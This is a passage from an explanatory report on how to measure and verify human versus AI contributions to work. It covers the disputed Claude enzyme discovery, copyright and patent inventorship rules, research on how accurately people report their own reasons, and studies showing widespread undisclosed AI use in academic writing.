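The measure can also overstate the human's contribution. For example, the analyst asked which of three start years would make the improvement look largest. If all three answers were equally likely beforehand, the answer "2019" had a surprisal of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once she had asked the question and supplied the data, only one answer was correct, so for a reliable model the surprisal drops almost to zero. Her measured contribution is then close to 100%, even though the AI did all the calculations.

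The formula also credits her with everything she types, including an idea the AI gave her yesterday. An auditor needs a model's probabilities to use it, and ordinary chat exports don't include them. The formula's advantage over an AI grader is that two auditors with the same model and text should get the same number, and can then argue about what it means.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme system

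In autumn 2026, a disagreement about contribution became public. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A series of repeated sequences sits next to it, similar to those that led biologists to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

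About 950 agents searched for 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent spotted the repeats "by eye".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares Anthropic's descriptions of what people contributed, which differ. According to the announcement, the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though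 not entirely". These statements could all be true if "found" refers only to the search, but a reader of the announcement would underestimate what people did after it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, said he and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. They had not published this work, but they had shared some of it with Claude while using the model to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on the information. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, also said many researchers knew about such systems, according to Bot Mutiny.

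Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, because his team's work was unpublished.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, explains that the agents found a pattern around an already known enzyme. One biologist argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does, which Anthropic had not yet done.

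Bot Mutiny mentions no release of the agents' logs. With Aletheia, by contrast, Google DeepMind published prompts and outputs. Complete logs from Anthropic would settle some of the dispute:

| Question | Could the agents' logs settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the initial prompt point towards these enzymes? | Yes |
| Did anyone steer the agents during the search? | Yes, if the logs include every instruction |
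| Who chose the 20 candidates and noticed the repeats? | Yes |
| Had earlier searches failed? | Only if Anthropic released those logs too |
| Did Claude learn about the system in training? | Probably not |
| Did Mestre's team know about the repeats first? | No |
| Does the finding deserve to be called a discovery? | No |

Anthropic could therefore publish the logs and largely settle how far people guided the search. Mestre's worry about training is much harder to resolve. If an agent had used "jumbotrons", his team's private nickname for the enzymes, that would be strong evidence of a leak. But its absence would prove little, because a model can use what it has learned without revealing the source. Only Anthropic's records of the training data could show whether his conversations were in it.

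The useful records for establishing who knew first are Mestre's dated chats with Claude, ideally in copies held by Anthropic. They could show what his team had already noticed. But even if his team found the system first, Anthropic's agents could still have found it independently.

### How copyright and patent offices count contribution

Under US law, ownership depends on who contributed what. The copyright and patent offices both require a human contributor, but they look for different kinds of contribution.

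Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that with the AI tools then generally available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the output to be its author. It reasoned that prompts mainly convey ideas, and that revising them many times doesn't help because the user is still choosing among results whose details the system determined. The Office decides case by case, but people can claim copyright in their own text or drawings if these remain recognisable in the output, in creative changes they make to it, and in how they select and arrange AI-generated material.

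Jason Allen ran into this rule when he tried to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He said he had used at least 624 prompts. The Office refused in 2023 because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. A complete log of the prompts would not have changed the decision, since the Office didn't doubt that he had written them.

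A record of the process can help if it shows the right sort of work. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that Kent Keirsey assembled by repeatedly choosing regions of a picture and having AI fill them in. The Office had first refused, but after Keirsey supplied more evidence, including a time-lapse video, it accepted that he had selected and arranged the AI-generated pieces. The registration covers that selection and arrangement, not the individual pieces.

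Under this approach, the analyst wrote the section that came out of the chat about dates and can claim it, even though the AI changed her mind. She probably can't claim the 800 words from the chat about clinics, although the idea was hers. If she applies for registration, she has to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than minimal, so an accurate log would help her fill in the form.

Under patent law, a person must have conceived the complete invention to count as an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the same test to people who use AI. It replaced guidance from 2024 that had used a test for joint inventors, based on whether the person contributed significantly. The Office now uses that test only when more than one human is involved. An AI system can't be an inventor, and the Office treats it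 as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software.

A chemist who types "find a molecule that blocks this receptor" has not conceived the molecule, because a general goal or research plan is not conception. If she specifies the molecule and the AI only predicts how to make it, she has a much stronger claim to have conceived it. The case is harder when the AI names the complete molecule and she recognises that it will work. Calling the AI a tool doesn't explain how she formed the idea in her own mind, and courts may have to decide whether understanding and adopting an output counts as conception.

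Examiners normally presume that an application names the right inventors, so they are unlikely to ask for the transcript. A competitor trying to invalidate the patent might demand it years later. A log in which the chemist describes the molecule before the AI does would be excellent evidence for her, because it is dated and there is a copy outside her control. She could lose the patent if the log shows that the AI described the molecule first.

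## How accurately people report their own reasons and contributions

Honest people can be wrong about their own reasons and contributions, and psychologists have studied these mistakes for half a century. An inventor in a patent dispute may sincerely but wrongly remember naming the molecule before the AI did. The waiting-times analyst may sincerely believe that she chose 2019 because it was the last normal year, even if she chose it because of the 18% figure. Deliberate concealment is a separate problem. People are fairly good at reporting what they did and thought, especially soon afterwards, but much worse at saying what caused a particular choice or how much of a joint effort was theirs.

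### Reasons, motives and causes

Someone who asks an analyst "Why did you choose 2019?" may want a reason that *justifies* the choice, the reason *she acted on*, or the *cause* of her choice. That 2019 was the last year before the pandemic helps justify the choice, even if she never thought of it. The reason she acted on could have been the size of the improvement. The cause need not be a reason at all. Perhaps the AI system listed the start years in order, and she tends to prefer whatever she reads last.

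The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between causes and reasons in *Intention* (1957). Someone who knocks a cup off a table may explain that he saw a face at the window and jumped. The face caused the accident, but he had no reason to knock the cup over and didn't do it intentionally. Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. If so, the analyst has some authority about what she was trying to do.

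Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a good reason for doing something and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The analyst may believe that 2019 was the last normal year and choose 2019 only because of the 18%. Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action, though philosophers who follow Anscombe dispute this. If Davidson is right, "I chose it because it was the last normal year" is partly a causal claim about the analyst's own mind, and she can get it wrong like any other.

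In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills observed that people state motives when someone questions their conduct, and that they draw on a vocabulary their listeners accept. A hospital analyst can justify choosing 2019 by calling it the "last normal year", but not by saying "it made us look good". Mills thought such words could affect what people do, because people often ask themselves beforehand what they could say if challenged, and may drop a plan if they have no acceptable answer. Even if the analyst wanted the largest number, she might have rejected 2019 if she'd had no respectable reason to give for it. Her stated reason would then have affected her choice, although it wasn't what attracted her to 2019. The phrase doesn't help an auditor decide what her motive was, since anyone in her office would probably have used it.

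### The stockings experiment

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers were shown four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

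In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They were more likely to say that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

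Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about their own reasons by judging which causes are plausible, much as a stranger would. In the same paper, they describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this. Women read a file about a job applicant and rated her in four ways. The researchers varied five facts across the files, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who saw only a brief description of each fact, guessed what its influence would be.

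| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and actual influence | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate, presumably because everyone knows that good academic results suggest intelligence. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports had little to do with the real influences but closely matched the outsiders' guesses. An analyst's stated reason therefore adds little if an auditor could have guessed it without asking her.

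Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the factors they manipulated may often have been only one cause among several.

### Choice blindness

The stockings study shows that the shoppers as a group were influenced by something they didn't report, but not that any particular shopper was wrong about their reasons, since some would have picked the pair on the right anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who misreported their reasons.

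Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 switches at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when the researchers included people who said later that they had noticed.

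The participants' explanations for choices they hadn't made were about as long, detailed and confident as their explanations for real ones. Some explanations fitted only the photograph they hadn't chosen. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he had chosen the woman for her dark hair. This is *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile.

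The effect also occurs with food and drink. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In an experiment with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikström found that people often later remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen.

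Something similar might happen with AI-written summaries. If a summary at the end of the waiting-times chat states that the analyst "chose 2019 as the last pre-pandemic year", she might accept this reason and sincerely defend it, even if it had never occurred to her. None of these experiments tested that situation. Choosing between strangers' faces takes seconds and has no consequences, while someone who has spent weeks on a report has more to remember and more reason to notice a mistake.

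### Objections to the experiments

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that some of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed the job-applicant experiment and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. They also questioned whether position was the right thing to ask the stockings shoppers about.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, developed that last point. People tend to examine a row of products from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair of stockings with the one before and prefers the newer pair unless it seems worse. If all the pairs are identical, she will choose the last one. Position affects her choice only by setting the order in which she looks, and she is right to say she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone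 who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say the day had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

They set four conditions for a fair test of whether people know what influenced them. The questions should concern information relevant to the choice, and researchers should ask them during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards. People should have the same cues in front of them as when they chose, and embarrassment or a wish to please the experimenter shouldn't affect their answers. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)*, a philosophical paper on the stockings study, makes the related objection that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, so the shoppers' ignorance of the causes doesn't show that they were wrong about how they decided.

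This defence makes the shoppers' explanations more respectable, but it helps an auditor less. None of the pairs was better than the others, so a shopper who reported choosing the best one was still mistaken. Suppose the analyst had picked 2019 from several equally good years because it came last in the AI's answer. She could truthfully report comparing the years on their merits, but the auditor would still want to know that their order had decided her choice.

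Choice blindness is harder to dismiss, because someone who chose a photo of a blonde woman can't have chosen it for her dark hair. It shows that people can confabulate without noticing, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary life.

### When people know why they chose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can be very accurate about some of their reasons. In their first studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated from the choices.

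The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers excluded them. Participants were less accurate about the method they used to turn the weights into a choice, such as considering only the most important attribute.

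Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them for working out that person's weights accurately. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that the choosers knew something about their own thinking that their behaviour didn't reveal. The choosers also did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

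These results fit part of Nisbett and Wilson's account. They expected people to be right when the real influences were noticeable and plausible, as the nine attributes were. But they were probably too pessimistic in claiming that people do no better than observers. The evidence from the two sides also concerns different influences. People can report how much weight they gave to a kitchen they were looking at, but they may not notice that the order in which they saw things affected them.

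The researchers could check people's self-reports because each person had made 100 similar choices, whereas an auditor of the waiting-times report has only one choice of start year to examine. But if the analyst says she always starts from the last normal year, the auditor can look at her earlier reports. Ten reports that follow this rule, including some where it made the hospital look worse, would support her explanation much better than a longer statement would.

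### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

How someone asks for a report also affects its accuracy. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that psychologists had been too quick to dismiss what people say about their thinking. They proposed that people can report whatever they are attending to at the moment, and that explaining it is a different task.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 while thinking aloud might say "six tens are sixty, six sevens are forty-two, a hundred and two". She is putting into words what she was thinking anyway. If the experimenter asks why she split 17 into 10 and 7, she has to give an explanation that may not have been part of her thinking, and doing so may change how she solves the next problem. Just after a short task she can still remember much of what she thought, but weeks later she has to fill the gaps by working out what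 she probably did. Nisbett and Wilson similarly predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped as time passed.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants to test this account. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did a task (the correlation was −0.03), but asking them to describe or explain their thinking improved their performance. Both kinds of report tended to slow people down.

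This supports thinking aloud as a way of recording thought without disturbing it. It doesn't show that the record is complete, because a person may perform normally while leaving out thoughts that are hard to put into words. This also means that an employer who makes analysts justify each step as they go will probably get better analysis but won't learn how they would have worked otherwise, though for many employers the better analysis would matter more.

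Like thinking aloud, a chat with an AI system takes place during the work. But the analyst writes her messages to get something done, so she may consider a start year and reject it without ever typing it. Still, when she asks which start year makes the improvement look largest, an auditor knows that she had this question in mind at that moment. Her explanation three months later is much weaker evidence of that.

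### Claiming too much of shared work

People also misjudge their share of joint work, which researchers can check by adding up everyone's estimates. Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, asked 37 married couples to estimate separately how much each partner was responsible for 20 activities, such as making breakfast. For most activities, the partners' estimates totaled more than 100%. If a wife claims 70% of the cooking and her husband claims 50%, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the total.

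Ross and Sicoly thought memory explained people's inflated claims of responsibility better than vanity did. People remembered more examples of what they had done themselves than of what their partner had done, partly because they had been there for everything they did themselves. Vanity doesn't fully explain the inflated claims, because people also claimed too much responsibility for things like starting arguments.

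Scientific journals often ask authors to say who designed a study, collected the data and wrote the paper. In *Reliability of disclosure forms of authors' contributions* (2007), Vesna Ilakovac and colleagues tested how consistent these declarations are by having authors who submitted papers to the *Croatian Medical Journal* complete the same form twice. More than two-thirds of the corresponding authors, who deal with the journal on behalf of the others, changed at least one answer about their own contributions.

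This inconsistency is less serious than it sounds, because a form with many boxes gives authors many chances to answer differently, and they may read a vague label like "conception and design" differently on different days. But if authors can't reproduce their own answers, a journal shouldn't treat one completed form as a precise record.

When a person works with an AI system, there is usually only one person to ask about who contributed what. If an analyst says she did 80% of a report, no colleague will claim to have done half of it and show that the two claims total more than 100%. The transcript can partly serve as that check.

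### Misremembering which ideas came from an AI

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people remember what an AI contributed. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with five short ideas for each problem and later wrote a sentence about each idea. They did about half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. The researchers didn't tell them they would have to remember any of it.

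About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. They said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were. The figures below are estimates from a statistical model.

| How the person found the idea | How the person wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea, out of 100 |
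|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| With AI | Alone | 38% | 79% | 80 |
| Alone | With AI | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 89% | 79 |

When an idea had come from the AI but participants had written it up themselves, they did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was, usually thinking it was their own. They were nearly as confident in these answers as when they had done everything themselves, and slightly less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

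One likely reason is that participants were partly guessing from the style. More than half said afterwards that features such as tone, grammar or length sometimes helped them decide. A person who recognises her own sentence may infer that the idea in it was hers too. The researchers estimated that when participants recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they didn't remember, they tended to guess that the idea was their own but that the AI had helped with the sentence.

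These were short ideas that paid volunteers had little reason to care about. An analyst would probably remember a major change of direction in her own report better. Participants also had to judge 40 of their own items, many of them similar and easy to mix up.

Even so, the pattern matters for disclosure because people commonly rewrite an AI's suggestions in their own words. In the chat about dates, the AI's objection led the analyst to write a new section herself. If she fills in a disclosure form the following week, she may unintentionally leave the objection out. She could also make the opposite mistake and credit the AI with her own comparison with other hospitals. Participants made that mistake with 36% of the ideas they had thought of alone and written up with AI. The transcript is better evidence of both contributions than her memory.

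### How professionals describe their use of AI

People may also misjudge their general habits. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes interviews that an AI system conducted with 1,250 professionals, 1,000 of them from the general workforce. One aim was to find out whether people used AI for *augmentation* (working on a task together with it) or *automation* (having it do the task directly).

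In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In the company's separate analysis of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified. This difference may mean that people overestimate their involvement, but it doesn't establish that.

But the interviews and the conversations came from different groups of people, and some interviewees may have used other companies' systems. Anthropic also notes that people may revise an answer after the chat ends, which would make a task look more automated in the log than it was. Social pressure could also have affected what people said in the interviews, since 69% of general-workforce professionals mentioned a stigma around using AI at work.

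The two sets of figures also count different things, so they could differ even if everyone's account were accurate. Suppose three people each give an AI ten tasks. Two of them collaborate on six tasks and automate four, while the third collaborates on two and automates eight. Two of the three people, or 67%, can truthfully say they mainly collaborate, but only 14 of the 30 tasks, or 47%, are collaborative.

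To check whether people describe their use of AI accurately, researchers would have to compare each person's answers with that person's logs. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* comes closer by studying a single company. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its programming tool, Claude Code. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. Transcripts can help to check which kinds of task people use the tool for, but they can't confirm the productivity figure because nobody recorded how long the same work would have taken without Claude.

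### Developers' estimates of their own speed

A randomised trial can provide the missing comparison. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two such trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

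In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%, according to a summary of the trial by Dubach (2026). Although they knew the work well, they were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

AI may no longer slow programmers down. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

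METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than they had a year before, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

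Time was also hard to measure in the second trial. Developers recorded how long each task took, and some found this difficult when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. If an agent spends an hour on a task and the developer spends ten minutes checking the result, either figure could be the time the task took. A log with timestamps would show both, but the researchers would still have to decide which to count.

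To estimate how much time AI saved, the developers had to compare their work with the same task done without AI, which they had no memory of because they never did it that way. Waiting for an agent may also feel easier than writing code by hand, and people could mistake less effort for less time. Similarly, someone who says "I would have thought of that anyway" has no memory to check the claim against.

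### Which statements deserve most weight

An auditor can give the most weight to what people wrote about their actions and thoughts while they were working. An analyst who writes "I have calculated the fall from 2017, 2018 and 2019" is reporting something she could observe herself doing. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than an observer about what they were attending to and planning. A statement of intention, such as "I want a year from before the pandemic", also deserves considerable weight if she made it before she saw the results.

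An analyst's statement about which consideration decided her choice deserves less weight, even if she wrote it at the time, as Millikan did with "Error high will not use". It deserves more if it describes a rule she has applied many times, because the auditor can compare it with her other choices, or if it contains something an outsider wouldn't have guessed and can check. For example, "I avoided 2018 because we changed how we count cancelled appointments that year" is more useful than "2019 was the last normal year".

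Percentages of credit and estimates of time saved deserve the least weight. Assigning credit requires people to recall other contributions, which they may have forgotten, and estimating time saved requires them to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise. Confidence and detail are both poor guides to accuracy. The memory experiment showed this for confidence, and people described faces they hadn't chosen in as much detail as those they had.

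An auditor who asks "Why did you choose 2019?" invites the analyst to find a respectable reason. She is more likely to answer accurately if the auditor asks which years she considered, what she had already seen when she decided, and whether anyone suggested 2019 to her. The auditor should ask within days. It is best to start with events outside the chat, such as an unrecorded conversation with her manager, so that the transcript doesn't shape her memory of them. The auditor should then show her the relevant messages, which can remind her what she had in front of her at the time.

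## Whether people disclose AI use honestly when rules require it

The waiting-times analyst declared "AI used for editing", although the system had done part of her analysis. She may have misremembered its contribution, as people often do, or deliberately left it out. When rules require people to declare AI use, most of those who use it for writing seem not to. Some are breaking the rules, while others believe they are exempt. Outsiders can find omissions by checking declarations against records kept by someone else, although this doesn't make everyone honest.

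### How a disclosure regime works

A *disclosure regime* is a set of rules requiring people to declare something, such as AI use or a financial interest. How well it works depends on what triggers the duty to declare, who receives the declaration, who can check it, and what happens to someone who makes a false one.

Most leading journals now require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no AI policy, 27 banned AI use and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

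Disclosure rules are often vague about which uses of AI authors must declare. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 top computer science conferences. Two of the field's main societies ask authors to declare any use but give little guidance on when or where. Some publishers exempt "light editing" without defining it, so an author who has a chatbot rephrase every sentence can sincerely believe there is nothing to declare. Bradford reports in The Scientist that Alex Glynn, a critic of He and Bu's conclusions, wants publishers to remove this ambiguity.

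Declarations of AI use usually go to editors and readers, who can't check them because they don't have the author's chats. Punishment therefore depends on somebody noticing a problem in the text. In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain invented references or other obviously AI-generated content, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). That rule catches authors who didn't read what the AI wrote, but it is unlikely to catch someone who uses AI heavily, checks the result carefully and declares nothing.

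### What authors declare

The JAMA Network's medical journals ask every author about AI use at submission. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2,257 (2.7%) of 82,829 manuscripts submitted between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. A later reply to a reader, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, mentions rates of up to 6%, and a rate of 5.7% for 49 BMJ Group journals in 2024.

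Computer scientists declare AI use far more often than engineers do. Mohapatra and Pruthi found statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, which encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate statement. How a publisher asks therefore probably makes a large difference, although computer scientists may also use AI more and feel less embarrassed about it.

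Readers may learn little even when the disclosure rate is high. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, which the 109 researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought rarely needed disclosing. The analyst's "AI used for editing" would look normal among these statements. One statement, that AI had polished the language but played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, appeared word for word in 95 submissions. That may have been true of some of them, but the authors clearly hadn't written it to describe their own work.

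### Comparing declarations with the text

Researchers estimate undeclared AI use in two ways. They can count words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "underscore", and calculate how far their frequency has risen above its earlier trend. This gives an estimate for a large group of papers but can't show which ones used AI. They can also run each paper through a trained detector, which misclassifies some papers.

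He and Bu looked for signs of AI mainly in word frequencies. They also searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 and found only 76, about 0.1%, that disclosed using AI for writing. By early 2025 the rate had reached 0.43%, which they estimated was one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI. Those signs grew equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. About 70% of journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in those journals, so there is little reason here to think that policies encourage disclosure. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, while some journals want the declaration just before the references or in the submission system. The 0.1% figure is therefore too low, though probably not by enough to explain the gap between disclosures and signs of AI.

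The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has better evidence about individual manuscripts. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector called Pangram on 46,500 abstracts submitted to its journals. It flagged 23% of those from 2024. It also flagged 40 of 18,467 manuscripts from before ChatGPT's release, a false-positive rate of 0.22%. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be mistakes. The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use, but *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), a summary of a report in Nature, says fewer than 25% did so. The detector can't distinguish between abstracts that AI wrote, translated or edited.

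False positives matter more when few papers contain AI text. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used a different detector on 7,251 articles published in JAMA Network Open between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195, and only six of these carried a disclosure that AI had been used in the writing. But the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles each month even before chatbots were popular. If it wrongly flags 1% of human writing, about 70 of the 195 were flagged wrongly. It also missed nine of the 15 articles with a disclosure, perhaps because their authors had used AI only lightly.

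Some researchers seem to leave their AI use undisclosed habitually. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She, a biologist in Singapore, used the AI-text detector Pangram to check papers from 13 biomedical journals. It flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, but found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of those from 2025. Six papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and none disclosed it. Among 18 other papers by the same senior authors, Pangram classed only two as fully human-written. Pangram is less reliable with new models, and when he had a recently released version of ChatGPT rewrite ten abstracts, it recognised seven.

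The latest estimates are much higher. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, analysed 207,111 papers and estimated that 54% of those from 2025 and 87% of those from the first half of 2026 had traces of AI. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed AI use, or about one for every 66 with a trace. The estimates depend on how often astronomers would have used the telltale words without chatbots, which nobody can observe. Under different assumptions, the 2025 estimate ranges from 36% to about 80%. Even at 36%, there would be 44 papers with a trace for every one that disclosed AI use.

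*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that the share of such publications had reached 89% by December 2025. Saad and Ting tested the method on full astronomy papers using neutral words such as "galaxy", which chatbots have no reason to favour. The estimate of AI use should have been zero but was 51%. The method had given correct answers in Holzwarth and colleagues' simulations, and its failure in astronomy doesn't prove that the biomedical figure is wrong, but ordinary changes in vocabulary could account for part of that figure.

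These studies are strong evidence that most authors who use AI for writing don't disclose it. They don't show how many authors break a rule, because word counts can't distinguish permitted polishing from AI writing that the journal required authors to disclose. They also can't detect AI help with ideas, calculations or the choice of a start year.

### Student declarations

Universities can ask students directly whether they declared their AI use. Chahna Gonsalves studied students at King's Business School in London, where coursework required a declaration form. QS Insights Magazine reports that 74% of students who had used AI didn't declare it. This figure comes from one business school in 2024, and students elsewhere may behave differently. The students who didn't declare their use weren't necessarily all dishonest. Loughborough University points out that students may misunderstand or forget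 the rules, feel ashamed, or doubt that staff will treat an honest answer fairly.

Even surveys probably understate concealment. The Cheat Sheet's *AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit* describes a study in which 9.6% of students admitted cheating with AI when researchers asked directly, while indirect questions yielded an estimate of 23.7%.

Some teachers report better results. At the University of Cape Town, every student on one course completed a declaration, and the convenor thought only a handful were dishonest. Times Higher Education's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* reports that 214 students on another course responded well to being allowed to use AI and asked to declare it. Allowing AI removes one reason to lie about using it. But a teacher who judges honesty by reading the work will notice only the undeclared AI use that shows in the writing. Kelly Webb-Davies similarly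 argues in *Proof or it didn’t happen* that declarations and detection together catch only honest students and people who use AI badly.

### The trust penalty

People who admit using AI have good reason to expect others to think less of them. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In one, students trusted a professor less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. The researchers attribute the loss of trust to a sense that using AI to do the work isn't legitimate. Trust fell however the disclosure was worded, and even when disclosure was mandatory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

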